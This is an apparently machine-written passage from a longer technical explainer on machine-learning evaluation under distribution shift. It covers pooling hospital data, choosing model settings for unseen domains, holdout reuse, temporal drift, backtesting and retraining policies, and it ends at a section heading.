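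Borrowing data from another source reduces chance error but adds bias if the sources differ. Suppose a hospital uses 100 of its own patients to estimate the death rate for a condition, and the true rate is 10 percent. Its estimate will typically be off by 3 percentage points through chance. Adding 900 patients from a hospital where the rate is 12 percent biases the estimate upward by 1.8 points but cuts the chance error to about 1 point, for a typical total error of 2.1 points, so borrowing helps. If the other hospital's rate is 15 percent, the bias is 4.5 points and borrowing hurts. Borrowing also hurts when the other rate is 12 percent if the first hospital has 1,000 patients of its own and borrows 9,000, because its own estimate would typically be off by only 0.95 points and pooling nearly doubles that error. *CTRL Your Shift* (2025) derives a general version for predictive models, in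 which the harm grows with the strength of the shift and the borrowed share of the data.

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, measured this trade-off at 12 American hospitals, using 1,500 intensive-care stays from each to predict deaths. Adding one hospital's records raised the AUC at a second hospital by 0.08 and lowered it at a third by 0.01. At another hospital, a simple model trained on local records alone had an AUC of 0.842. Adding records from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, while adding as many from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. Each test used 400 patients, and at most hospitals only 20 to 40 of them died, so the smaller changes could be due to chance.

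The researchers measured similarity by training a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart. A model trained at one hospital tended to do worse at the other when the classifier could separate their records more easily, but the correlation was only −0.30, which accounts for about 9 percent of the variation. Differences in patients' age, sex and race did not reliably predict performance. The effect of adding data also depended on the kind of model. In one case, data from the three least similar hospitals slightly helped a neural network, although it had been expected to hurt.

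Pooling can also create a false cue that neither hospital's data contained. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, trained networks to find diseases in chest X-rays from four large collections, treating each collection as a hospital. In one collection 6.8 percent of the images show pneumonia, and in another 1.3 percent. Within either collection, all the images have the same source, so the source can't help a network predict disease. In the merged data, an image from the first is about five times as likely to show pneumonia as one from the second, so a network can lower its loss by recognising the hospital. A network could distinguish two of the collections from the other two almost perfectly using only a patch of 8 by 8 pixels at the centre of the image.

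Compton and colleagues split the test patients into four groups, those with and without the disease at each of two hospitals, and recorded the lowest accuracy among the groups. Adding the second hospital's data to the training set lowered this minimum in 47 of 108 comparisons, even though half of the groups came from the added hospital. In 37 of the 47, accuracy rose for patients whom the false cue classifies correctly and fell for the others, such as people with pneumonia at the hospital where it is rare.

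Much of this harm would not show up in an average, and an earlier study of pooled X-rays found better average results. The measure also depends on using a single cutoff for both hospitals. If the cue's main effect is to raise every score at one hospital, a separate cutoff for each hospital, like the local alert thresholds for the sepsis model, might undo part of the harm.

A more common remedy is to balance the data by discarding healthy images from the hospital with less disease until the disease rates match. Balancing improved 45 of the 47 cases where pooling had hurt, but only 33 of them then beat training on one hospital alone. It also made results worse in 26 of the 61 cases where pooling had helped, probably because it throws data away.

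### Deciding which sources to add

Pooling can still help in general. In *Exploring the limits of localization*, the average accuracy of a model that predicts kidney injury kept rising as a network grew to 23 hospitals, and about half of the gain came from the first four. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) found that data from other health systems were most useful where local records were scarce, as one would expect from the invented death rates. Pooling also seems to help most at sites that supplied no data. As researchers added training sites to an epilepsy model in *Evaluating the generalisability of region-naïve machine learning algorithms*, its AUC rose from 0.90 to 0.92 at new sites and fell from 0.94 to 0.93 at the sites it had trained on, though the fall may be due to chance.

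The gains are uneven, though, and a developer can't easily predict which sites will benefit. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, training on all seven hospitals raised the AUC by about 0.04 on average, but further training on increasing amounts of data from community hospitals steadily made the model worse at academic ones. In *A Multisite Super Learner for Survival Prediction with Limited Target-Site Data* (2026), borrowing from other centres helped at six of ten dementia research centres. The paper attributes the difference to whether a centre had a close match among the others, but its figures fit that explanation poorly, since one centre with a very close match gained little and another with no close match did gain.

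An ordinary held-out test doesn't help a developer choose the mix of training data, and it can mislead. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) examined large tables of records from practical prediction tasks. On several of them, adding training data past a certain amount improved the score on familiar data but lowered it on shifted data. A developer who saw only the score on familiar data would have kept adding more. In *Early recognition of sepsis-associated acute kidney injury*, adding a local hospital's records to an American database made the model slightly worse on the American patients and clearly better on the local ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on where doctors will use the model.

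Labelled cases from the place of use also help the developer choose training data, because the developer can train with and without each source and compare the results on those cases. Without them, the choice is partly a guess. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026) tested models for detecting glaucoma, an eye disease, on a collection of photographs that they had not trained on. Training on two other collections together gave an AUC 0.048 lower than training on the better of the two alone, but finding out which one was better required labels from the test collection.

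## Choosing a model's settings for a domain it has not seen

After choosing the training data, a developer still has to choose the model's settings, such as the learning rate and the length of training. Nobody can calculate the best values in advance, so developers train a candidate model with each of many combinations, score the candidates on validation data and keep the best. This procedure is called model selection. It also covers when to stop training, since a developer can save a copy of the model every few hundred steps and treat each copy as a candidate.

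If data are scarce, the developer can use k-fold cross-validation instead of a single validation set. The developer splits the data into k parts, trains k models that each leave out a different part, and averages their scores on the parts they left out. Every case is then used for both training and validation, but this takes k times as much computation.

Both procedures work well when the validation cases come from the domain where people will use the model. A developer who wants to sell to a hospital that supplied no data has no such cases, so they have to judge the candidates on something else.

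### Three ways to score the candidates

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes three methods that researchers had been using to choose a model's settings, often without saying which. Suppose a developer has labelled scans from hospitals A, B and C and will sell the model to hospital D.

In pooled validation, the developer holds back some scans from each of A, B and C, merges them into one validation set and picks the candidate with the highest accuracy on it. This assumes that D's scans are distributed much like the mixture from the other three.

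In leave-one-domain-out validation, the developer trains three models with each combination of settings, each trained on two of hospitals A, B and C and scored on the third. The developer picks the settings with the best average score and retrains on all three hospitals. This assumes that all four hospitals are like random draws from one population, so that scores on the left-out hospitals are a fair guide to how well the settings will work at hospital D.

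The last method uses labelled cases from D itself. Researchers call it oracle selection because a developer facing a truly unseen domain would not have those labels. In a research paper, it can make a training method look better than it would be for that developer. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore do not accept it as a valid way to compare methods, though they report its results as a reference point.

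Practice still varies. According to *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising people's activities from motion sensors, most studies in that field use pooled validation. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) also uses it, and reports only the configuration it selected, as a company would have to. But *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) selects settings using the test domain. Its scores are therefore not directly comparable with those of the smartphone study, even though both describe accuracy in a domain absent from training.

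Leaving out a domain looks the most realistic of the methods that need no target data, and it estimates accuracy in a new domain better than ordinary cross-validation does. In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) trained four kinds of model to recognise heart conditions in 103,438 ECG recordings from five sources in China, the United States and Europe. Ordinary cross-validation consistently overestimated accuracy at a new source, even with data pooled from several sources. Leaving out whole sources gave estimates with almost no bias, though they varied more.

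To choose settings, a developer needs a score that ranks the candidates correctly, and a score can estimate accuracy well without doing so. If pooled validation overstates every candidate's accuracy by 10 points, it still ranks the best candidate first. Validation on a left-out domain may or may not rank the candidates better. In *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026), validation on a left-out training domain did not select candidates that did better in the test domain.

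### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing settings is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model. The line between parameters and settings is partly conventional, since a developer could treat any parameter as a setting and search for its value. In choosing either, the developer uses old cases to infer what will work on new ones, which requires an assumption about how the two are related. They therefore consider a training method for unseen domains incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose its settings.

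By 2020 researchers had published dozens of such methods. Some penalise a network if its internal representation of the data differs between domains, and others give more weight to the domains with the largest errors. Papers used different networks and different ways of choosing settings, so nobody could tell how much of a reported gain came from the method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test called DomainBed, with seven image collections. They used it to compare eight special methods with plain training, which minimises the average error on all the source data. For each method and target domain they tried 20 random configurations, and they repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

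When the researchers tuned all the methods in the same way, no specialized method beat plain training by more than a point on average, whichever way they chose the settings. Plain training also beat the best published results on the four collections where they compared the two. The researchers attribute this to a larger network, training on altered copies of the images and careful tuning, and accept that some of the older methods might improve with the same changes. The networks are small by today's standards, but the experiment changed what counted as a fair comparison.

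Their results also show how much the selection method matters. These are the accuracies for plain training, with an average that leaves out one unusual collection, Colored MNIST:

| How they chose the settings | All seven collections | Without Colored MNIST | Wildlife cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation | 67.0% | 69.5% | 47.2% |
| Leaving one domain out | 63.8% | 68.7% | 46.2% |
| Labelled target data | 68.9% | 70.7% | 52.7% |

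Colored MNIST is an artificial task in which the colour of a handwritten digit helps to predict its label, but this relation changes between domains. It has only three domains, so when one is the target and another is left out, each model trains on a single domain. Leaving a domain out gave 34 percent accuracy on this task, and pooled validation gave 52 percent. Without Colored MNIST, pooled validation is ahead of leaving a domain out by only 0.8 points. Labelled target data add another 1.2 points, mostly from the wildlife cameras, where the model must recognise animals at a new location.

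### A selection rule tested on new domains

A cleverer rule for combining the scores might still beat pooled validation. But a researcher who tries many rules on the same benchmarks and reports the best one has fitted the rule to those benchmarks. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, avoided this by designing a rule on two image collections and fixing it before running anything on two others.

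1. Train a network with each of 64 configurations of six settings, including the learning rate and the dropout rate (how much of the network training switches off at random to prevent overfitting).
2. Score all 64 by pooled validation and keep the best 16.
3. For each of the 16, leave out every source domain in turn. Take the average accuracy on the left-out domains and subtract the standard deviation between them.
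4. Choose the configuration with the highest result.

Subtracting the standard deviation from the average favours settings that perform consistently across domains. A configuration that scores 90, 80 and 70 percent on three left-out domains has an average of 80 and a standard deviation of 8.2, so its result is 71.8. A configuration that scores 75 percent on all three has a standard deviation of zero, so its result is 75 and it ranks higher.

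The two new collections had 14 domains in total: four wildlife camera locations and computer-generated images of the interiors of ten car models. For each domain, Zaveri trained new models on all the other domains in the same collection, using the settings chosen by the rule and those chosen by pooled validation, with five random seeds for each. Zaveri then compared the two sets of models on the domain left out of training.

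The rule raised accuracy by 0.097 percentage points on average, with a 95 percent interval from −0.685 to +0.960. It improved accuracy in five domains and reduced it in nine. The largest gain was 2.7 points, at one of the camera locations, and the largest loss was 4.3 points, in one of the cars. The 0.097-point average gives the two collections equal weight. Weighting the 14 domains equally instead gives an average loss of about 0.05 points.

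The interval includes both a gain of almost a point and a loss of more than half a point, so this result does not establish that the two ways of choosing are equally good. It also does not show that leaving out domains fails in general, because Zaveri tested only one rule on one small pretrained network, with short training runs and only images. Accuracy also varied between seeds by more than the average effect.

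It does show that a better score on the source domains is weak evidence that settings will work better on a new one. In all 14 cases, the rule's choice beat pooled validation's choice on the rule's own measure of steadiness, but it did better on the target in only five. Zaveri offers several possible explanations but cannot tell which of them apply. The known domains may differ from each other in ways that have little to do with how the new one differs from them. Each model in step 3 also trains on one fewer domain than the final model, so the best settings for the two may differ.

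As with data mixtures, a score can rank the candidates well overall but be unreliable among the best ones. Zaveri tested all 64 candidates on each target in the two collections used to design the rule. On average, the ranking by pooled validation had a correlation of 0.87 with the true ranking, and its choice was 0.9 points below the best candidate. The plain average over left-out domains had a correlation of 0.82, but its choice was 2.1 points below the best. The typical candidate was between 2.8 and 9.5 points below the best, so searching was worthwhile. Most of the benefit came from avoiding bad settings, which pooled validation already does.

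The results also show that hindsight can mislead. Zaveri tried limiting the rule to the top eight settings in pooled validation, and across all four collections this did 0.37 points worse than pooled validation. The shortlist had seemed promising because the rule's choice won five times and lost three when it ranked in the top eight, but lost all six times when it ranked lower.

Pooled validation therefore seems a sensible default for a developer with no target data. It also requires fewer training runs. It took 2,688 runs on the 14 domains, and the extra step of leaving out domains took another 4,896.

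### How repeated selection spoils a test

Even when the domain has not changed, the best of many scores is too high, as the first section explained, and the size of the excess is easy to estimate. Suppose 64 candidates are all right 80 percent of the time, and a developer scores them on 1,000 validation cases. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of

√( 0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000 ) ≈ 1.26 percentage points

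If the candidates make their errors independently, the highest of 64 such scores will on average be about 2.3 standard deviations above the true accuracy. The top-scoring candidate will appear to be right about 83 percent of the time, 3 points more than it really is. With 10,000 validation cases, the overestimate would be about 0.9 points.

Different models' errors are rarely independent, which reduces the harm. Mania, Miller and colleagues compared 66 image models on ImageNet in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019). Two models were typically both right or both wrong on 85 percent of the pictures, compared with the 62 percent expected if their errors were independent. If the 64 candidates' errors overlapped as much, the winner's score would be about 2 points too high instead of 3.

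The damage can be much greater if a developer uses earlier scores to decide what to try next. If the developer fixes k models in advance and scores them on n test cases, the error in the scores grows slowly with k, roughly as √(log k / n). When each choice depends on the results so far, the error can grow as fast as √(k/n).

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, used pure noise to show that a holdout set can overstate a classifier's accuracy when it is also used to choose the classifier's inputs. They generated 10,000 random measurements for each case and assigned the labels by chance, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50 percent. They then selected 500 measurements that happened to correlate with the labels in both the training set and the holdout set, each with 10,000 cases, and combined them into a classifier.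 Its accuracy on the holdout set was over 63 percent, because the measurements' slight chance correlations with the holdout labels added up.

Their remedy, the reusable holdout, limits what the developer can learn from the holdout set. The developer never sees those cases and submits each model to a program that compares its scores on the training set and the holdout set. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, the program returns only the training score. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with a little random noise added. The program stops after it has returned a fixed number of holdout scores. Dwork and colleagues proved that a developer can check an enormous number of models this way and still get accurate scores, provided that few of the checks reveal overfitting. In the noise experiment, the program prevented the false result.

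The proof assumes that the holdout cases are independent draws from a single distribution. A reusable holdout can stop a developer from overfitting to hospital A's validation set, but it doesn't make that set any more similar to hospital D's data.

### Whether rankings survive

Researchers had tuned image models on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test pictures for nearly a decade, so there was good reason to suspect that the reported progress was partly overfitting. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) collected new test pictures from the same sources, following the original procedures as closely as they could.

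Every model did worse on the new test pictures, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the models' ranking hardly changed. Each point gained on the old pictures came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet pictures and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 pictures. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old pictures, newer models should have gained less on the new pictures than on the old ones.

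Recht and colleagues therefore attribute most of the drop to a small distribution shift. Their new pictures were probably slightly harder, because paid workers had to judge which ones showed the right object. When the researchers drew from the same pool but favoured pictures that more workers had accepted, average accuracy rose by up to 14 points. They could not rule out overfitting that lowers every model's score equally.

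This is good evidence that a large test set can stay reliable after years of use. Mania and colleagues calculated that 50,000 ImageNet pictures are enough to score more than 257,000 typical models to within a point, as long as the models are fixed in advance. A hospital with a few hundred labelled patients does not have that protection. The ranking was also less stable near the top, where the model in fourth place on the old pictures came first on the new ones and the previous leader came third. These models had been only 0.4 points apart, and the best few candidates in a search over settings may be just as close.

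### What a search over settings cannot find

Even unlimited validation data from the known domains can fail to show which candidate is best, as in the earlier example of the odd and even points. In the hardest version of Colored MNIST, colour is a better guide to the label than the digit's shape in both source domains, but the relation between colour and label is reversed in the target. Models that rely on colour score best in pooled validation. Holding out one source domain doesn't reveal the problem, because colour predicts the label in both. Trying a thousand more configurations would only find models that use colour more effectively. Those models would be the right choice if the target kept the old relation, and the source data doesn't show whether it does.

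Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, tried to improve the choice of settings by penalizing differences in how a network represents the known domains. They proved that lowering the error on known domains can conflict with making the network's representations of known and new domains similar, so a developer who selects only for low error may choose badly. On this version of Colored MNIST, their rule gave better results for 9 of 12 training methods. The best accuracy rose from about 10 percent to 15.6 percent, while random guessing would give 50 percent. The rule helped 7 of the 12 methods on one ordinary image collection and 8 on another, and hurt the others.

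Developers often know something about a new domain even when they have no data from it. In *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization*, Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum (2024) used such knowledge to build a validation set. They altered the source images in 76 ways, such as changing colours or textures, and chose the candidate model that did best on the altered copies. In tests on new domains that included sketches, paintings and slides from other hospitals, the chosen models reached over 98 percent of the accuracy that they would have had if selected on the test data.

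Compared with ordinary validation, this raised accuracy by a relative 15.4 percent when the researchers were choosing among training methods, but by only 1.6 percent when they were tuning the learning rate. The gain was probably larger for training methods because they differed in how much they relied on shape or texture, which the altered images tested. The learning rate mostly affects how well a model learns whatever the data contain, which ordinary validation can already measure.

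The altered images work because they add information that the source images lack, such as that a dog is still a dog when its colours change. Someone has to know that the alteration leaves the right answer unchanged for the task. Altering colours would be a poor test for a model that classifies stained tissue if the colour of the stain is part of the diagnosis. The alterations also have to be new to the model. When Efthymiadis and colleagues used the same alterations in training and validation, the scores were too high again, so they kept some types of alteration out of training.

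Without such knowledge, the developer needs labelled cases from the new domain, and the number depends on which mistake the developer wants to avoid. Twenty would be enough to reveal a model that is right only 10 percent of the time there, but choosing reliably between a model that is right 80 percent of the time and one that is right 81 percent of the time would take about 10,000, even if their errors overlapped as much as those of the ImageNet models.

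## How long a test result stays valid

Labelled cases from the hospital that will use a model show how well the model worked there when the cases were collected. The hospital will then use the model for months or years, while its patients, equipment and treatments change. Distribution shift over time is called drift. Drift can change how often each input occurs, how common each answer is, or which answer is right for a given input, all of which can also differ between two hospitals.

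### Why a test score has no expiry date

Drift can be sudden, gradual or recurring. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) gives the examples of a fraud pattern that changes overnight, preferences that shift over several weeks, and behaviour that alternates between weekdays and weekends. The system can also cause drift, as described in the next section.

An ordinary test does not measure how long its result will stay valid. The error ceiling in the first section depends on the observed error, the number of test cases and the confidence level. It has no term for time, because the calculation assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the test cases. A model that reads handwritten digits and one that detects card fraud could both score 98 percent on 10,000 cases and have the same ceiling, although fraudsters change their methods much faster than people change their handwriting.

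*Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) proves that retraining cannot remove the problem of sudden drift. Suppose the world occasionally changes in jumps, each independent of everything observed before it. If a jump adds a certain amount to the model's loss on average, the total extra loss grows in proportion to the number of jumps, however often the developer retrains on past data. The result holds only if the jumps are independent in this way. A developer can prepare for seasons and long trends because they appear in old data, but old data may contain no sign of a new virus.

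### Estimating a shelf life from past data

Developers can estimate how long a model will last by training it only on data from before a chosen past date and testing it on data from after that date, a method that investors call backtesting. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2022) built software for doing this with medical records, described in *Model Evaluation in Medical Datasets Over Time*. They observe that researchers usually split patients at random across the whole study period. The training set then includes patients from the same months as the test set, so the score doesn't measure any loss of accuracy over time.

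1. Pick a past date and set aside everything after it, including outcomes that became known only later.
2. Choose the settings and train the model on what remains.
3. Score that fixed model on each later month or year, in order.
4. Repeat from other starting dates, because a single one may fall just before an unusual change.

Suppose a backtest shows that a model starts at 90 percent accuracy and loses half a percentage point a month, and its users need it to stay above 85 percent. At that rate, its accuracy falls to 85 percent at month 10, and it no longer meets the requirement. If true outcomes arrive three months late, the developer won't see this until month 13.

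An alarm set at 85 percent would go off too late. If it takes a month to train and check a replacement, the developer has to start at month 9 to finish by month 10. The latest outcomes available at month 9 are from month 6, when the model was still 87 percent accurate, so the developer has to set the alarm at 87 percent. Chance also makes the decline harder to see. With 1,000 cases a month, a monthly score near 87 percent has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, more than twice the monthly loss.

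A backtest can also compare training on all past data with training on only recent data, since older records add cases but may be out of date. Schuessler, Fleming and colleagues examined this trade-off in *Diagnostic framework to validate clinical machine learning models locally* and found moderate signs of drift in data on cancer patients.

Backtesting gives a reliable estimate of how long a test result stays valid only if the future changes about as fast as the past did. A hospital that backtested a model on its records from 2010 to 2019 would have had no warning of how the pandemic would change its mix of patients.

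### The 91 percent figure

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, by Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), is the most widely quoted study of how models age. It tested four standard types of model on each of 32 datasets, making 128 pairs of model type and dataset. The types were a linear regression, a small neural network and two methods that combine many decision trees (a random forest and gradient boosting). The models predicted the next day's temperature and humidity in Basel, delays at four outpatient clinics, flight delays at 15 American airports and the closing prices of 11 stocks.

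For each pair they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each time they picked a random date t, trained a model on the preceding year and measured its mean squared error (MSE) twice, on test data from the time of training and on data from d days later. The ratio

E(d) = MSE(t + d) / MSE(t)

is 1 if the error has not changed and 2 if it has doubled. Vela and colleagues reported that models degraded with age in 91 percent of the pairs.

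The 91% figure is a share of 128 combinations that the researchers chose. None of the models had been deployed, and 26 of the 32 datasets concern airports or stocks. The figure also doesn't measure how bad the decline was, because it covers both slow and explosive growth in error, and the paper states no minimum rise that counted as degradation. Others still repeated it as a fact about machine learning in general. Towards Data Science's *91% of ML Models Degrade in Time* describes the study as one of models "after deployment", and the monitoring company Fiddler AI makes the same general claim in *91% of ML Models Degrade Over Time*.

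The choice of data could have raised or lowered the figure. The researchers left out datasets with abrupt changes, which should have made the models last longer. But some of the tasks put older models at a disadvantage. A random forest, for example, can't predict a price above the highest one in its training data, so it will eventually fail on a stock that keeps rising.

The patterns they found are more useful than the percentage. Some models stayed accurate for several years. On one dataset, a neural network did well for about a year and then deteriorated very quickly, while a linear regression trained and tested on the same data remained accurate. Other models kept a low typical error while the gap between their better and worse results widened. A developer who tracked only the typical error would miss this change. At some airports and clinics, errors rose and fell on a yearly cycle even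 though the original data showed no seasonal pattern.

A model's settings, the amount of training data and even the random seed could change how well its accuracy held up over time. This is another example of underspecification, since two models that start out equally accurate can stay accurate for very different lengths of time. Only backtesting each model will reveal the difference.

A model with fixed parameters computes the same function every day, so its expected error can change only if the cases change. Vela and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift. Their results do support the narrower claim that measuring drift in the data is a poor way to predict when a particular model will fail, because models differ so much in their sensitivity to the same change.

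### Models that lasted for years

Some medical models have lost little performance over many years. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, Zhao, Shu and colleagues (2026) predicted deaths among intensive-care patients in Hong Kong. They trained ten models, each on patients from a single year between 2008 and 2017, and tested them all on patients from 2018. The model from 2008 had an AUC of 0.852, less than 0.03 below the 0.878 of the model from 2017. The best model, at 0.881, came from 2013. Zhao and colleagues recommend regular retraining, but a hospital that already had the 2013 model would not have raised its AUC by retraining on patients from a later year.

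*Predictors of conversion from major depressive disorder to bipolar disorder* describes a similarly stable model from Catalonia. Its C-statistic, a measure similar to AUC for events that happen over time, was 0.747 on the patients from 2010 to 2015 used to train it and 0.741 on patients from 2016 to 2019. In *Predicting tigecycline-related adverse events in infected patients*, newer data did not clearly help a model that predicts liver injury from the antibiotic tigecycline either. The original and updated versions did not differ significantly, but with 380 patients, the later test could easily have missed a modest improvement.

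*AI Gone Astray* (2022) tested copies of commercial sepsis models on public hospital records covering a decade. Some of the models deteriorated. One that used the same inputs as Epic's sepsis model fell from an AUC of 0.729 to 0.525, barely better than chance.

How long a test result stays valid also depends on what the developer measures. AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, so it can stay high while the predicted risks become wrong. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* describes a model with this problem. On 152 later patients, its AUC was still 0.88, but its predicted risks were too high on average and too extreme. The calibration slope, which should be 1, was 0.58. A ward could still use this model to see its highest-risk patients first, but if it treated everyone above a fixed risk, it would treat too many.

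### Whether regular retraining solves the problem

If a company replaces its model often enough, how long each version stays reliable might hardly matter. Rahman and Tabassum (2026) tested this on 1.35 million loans in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*. They trained a model to predict defaults using loans issued before 2010, then evaluated it on each year's loans from 2010 to 2018. They compared leaving the model unchanged with three ways of maintaining it. One was recalibration, which adjusts the probabilities to match recent outcomes without changing how the model ranks borrowers. To compare the amount of maintenance, they counted each recalibration as 1 unit and each retraining as 5.

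| Policy, 2010 to 2018 | Average AUC | Average gap between predicted and actual default rates | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 3.5 points | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 2.6 points | 9 |
| Retrain every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 2.5 points | 45 |
| Update only when triggered | 0.641 | 3.2 points | 12 |

Retraining every year gave the best predictions. Part of the gain may come from training on more loans, because the researchers did not hold the amount of training data fixed. Compared with leaving the model alone, yearly recalibration improved the average probabilities but made results vary more from year to year. With only nine years to compare, the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the difference in variation may be due to chance.

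The triggered policy retrained once and recalibrated twice, which comes to 7 units at these prices. The reported total of 12 probably also includes the initial training. Even at 12 units, the policy kept about 60 percent of the gain in AUC for about a quarter of the cost, but this probably overstates how well it would work in practice. Rahman and Tabassum chose its thresholds by trying 69 combinations on the same nine years of data they used to score it, and a lender in 2010 would have had to choose thresholds without that data. They also assume that the lender knows one year's defaults in time to train on them the next year, but many loans take longer than that to default.

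Dasari compared retraining policies in 3,933 simulated runs, each with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 retrainings and a delay before a new model replaced the old one. The main tests used artificial streams of 10,000 cases, with drift starting halfway through. The table gives the average accuracy after the drift began for models that stayed fixed between retrainings.

| When the model is retrained | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
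|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When recent errors pass a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When a statistical test detects a change in errors | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Retraining on a fixed schedule beat both policies that retrained only after signs of a problem, except under recurring drift, where the schedule did worse by a statistically insignificant margin. Chance variation often triggered the error threshold, and when delays were short, that policy used up its retrainings before the drift began. The statistical test often missed gradual drift because errors never rose sharply enough to trigger it. The experiment somewhat favoured the schedule, since drift always began at the midpoint, when about half of the scheduled retrainings remained.

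Delay can also waste part of a retraining budget. If the company schedules a retraining every 500 cases, but each takes 520 cases to complete and only one can run at a time, it misses every second one. It then completes only about 10 of the 20 retrainings it budgeted for.

Dasari found that when models learned a little from every new case, no retraining policy did meaningfully better than never retraining them. But Dasari used a simple linear model and supplied the correct answer immediately after each prediction, which a lender that waits years for outcomes can't do. Also, a model that changes after every case is no longer exactly the one that was tested.

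A change in the data does not always require a new model. In one fraud dataset that Dasari considered, 190 of 428 inputs had shifted significantly between the earlier and later transactions, but the model's performance did not consistently fall. The statistical test for shifts still used its entire budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial configurations.

### Testing the replacement

A retrained model needs its own test because it may be better on average and still fail on cases that the old one handled correctly. Suppose the old model is right on 90 of 100 cases, and the new one corrects six of its mistakes but makes four new ones. Accuracy rises to 92 percent, but anyone who relied on the four answers that are now wrong is worse off. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) calls these new mistakes "negative flips" and points out that two updates with the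 same accuracy can have very different numbers of them. In *Retrofit* (2025), a malware detector that was simply trained further on each new year's samples did well on new threats but retained less of what it had learned about old ones than any other method compared.

After a sudden change, a developer can either retrain at once on few new cases or keep a bad model in use while collecting more. There may be no simple rule for how many cases are enough. In *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026), a neural network retrained on cases from after the change had an average squared error on one dataset of 9.9 with 128 cases, 23.9 with 512 and 11.0 with 2,048. The new model will also get worse over time. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), retraining improved fraud detection in every later period, but each retrained model then declined like the one before it.

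Faulty data can also be mistaken for drift. When software starts recording missing blood tests as zero, as in the earlier example, the model's errors may rise as they would if the patients had changed. Retraining would fit a new model to the fault, and errors could rise again when somebody repaired the software. The right response is to fix the data and keep the old model, or restore it if it has been replaced.

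*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic procedure that retrains a model only if a detector signals drift, at least 70 percent of the labels in the training window have arrived, and accuracy has fallen by at least 5 points. If the detector signals drift but the other conditions do not hold, the procedure alerts a person and keeps the current model.

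Each retrained model then goes through a trial. It handles a fifth of the cases until 300 of them have labels, and then all cases until 600 have labels. The procedure restores the old model if the new one does clearly worse than the old one, if it does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or if the inputs look corrupted.

The researchers compared this with six other policies on 13 data streams, including flight delays, electricity prices and readings from insect sensors. Each policy gained a point for every correct prediction and lost points for its actions. When the penalty for retraining was one point, the best policy on every stream was either to retrain regularly or to retrain whenever the detector signalled drift, though on one stream doing nothing was equally good. Removing the trial, and rollback with it, improved the procedure's result on 11 of the 13 streams, because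 many of the new models rejected in the trial would have been worth using. The full procedure beat all three of regular retraining, detector-triggered retraining and doing nothing on only four streams, and only when the penalty for retraining was at least 41 to 237 points, depending on the stream.

The procedure did not handle corrupted data well either. Its input check caught 99.9 percent of crude corruption but only 0.5 percent of a subtler kind that the researchers designed to evade it. In the subtle case, the trial triggered rollbacks after the corruption began in 22 of 30 runs. The procedure still finished about 25,800 points behind detector-triggered retraining on a stream of 539,000 flights, partly because its new models had fewer labelled cases to learn from. Another cause may be that the corruption was permanent, so models trained on corrupted inputs kept receiving inputs of the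 same kind.

These results are good evidence that caution has drawbacks, and that a company predicting flight delays may do best to retrain often and accept an occasional bad version. They are weaker evidence about medicine, because every mistake counts equally in the scoring. A hospital has more reason to run a trial if one bad version could miss dozens of sepsis cases before anyone noticed.

Frequent retraining can also fail to improve accuracy. On a stream of about a million poker hands with no known drift, regular retraining replaced the model 379 times without increasing the number of correct predictions, while the cautious procedure never retrained.

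Testing each replacement model also takes time. When labels arrived 800 cases late, a full cycle from the start of drift to an approved new model took about 6,390 cases, or more if the detector was slow. If conditions change again within that time, the replacement is out of date before it is approved. The procedure clearly beat detector-triggered retraining on two of the three streams where changes were far enough apart for a full cycle, and on none of the four where changes came closer together.

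## When using the system changes what it predicts

Ordinary drift would happen even if nobody used the model, but some changes happen because people act on its predictions. A sepsis alarm leads doctors to treat patients earlier. A lender charges more interest to applicants its model rates as risky, which makes their loans harder to repay.

Records from before release can't show how large these effects will be. Suppose a developer tests a sepsis alarm on last year's patients at the hospital that will use it. The doctors who treated those patients never saw an alert, so the outcomes show only what happens without the alarm. More old records would make the estimate of those outcomes more precise but wouldn't show what happens with the alarm. Backtesting has the same limit, and so do silent evaluations like those of Epic's new sepsis model, in which no clinician saw the scores.

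### A distribution that depends on the model

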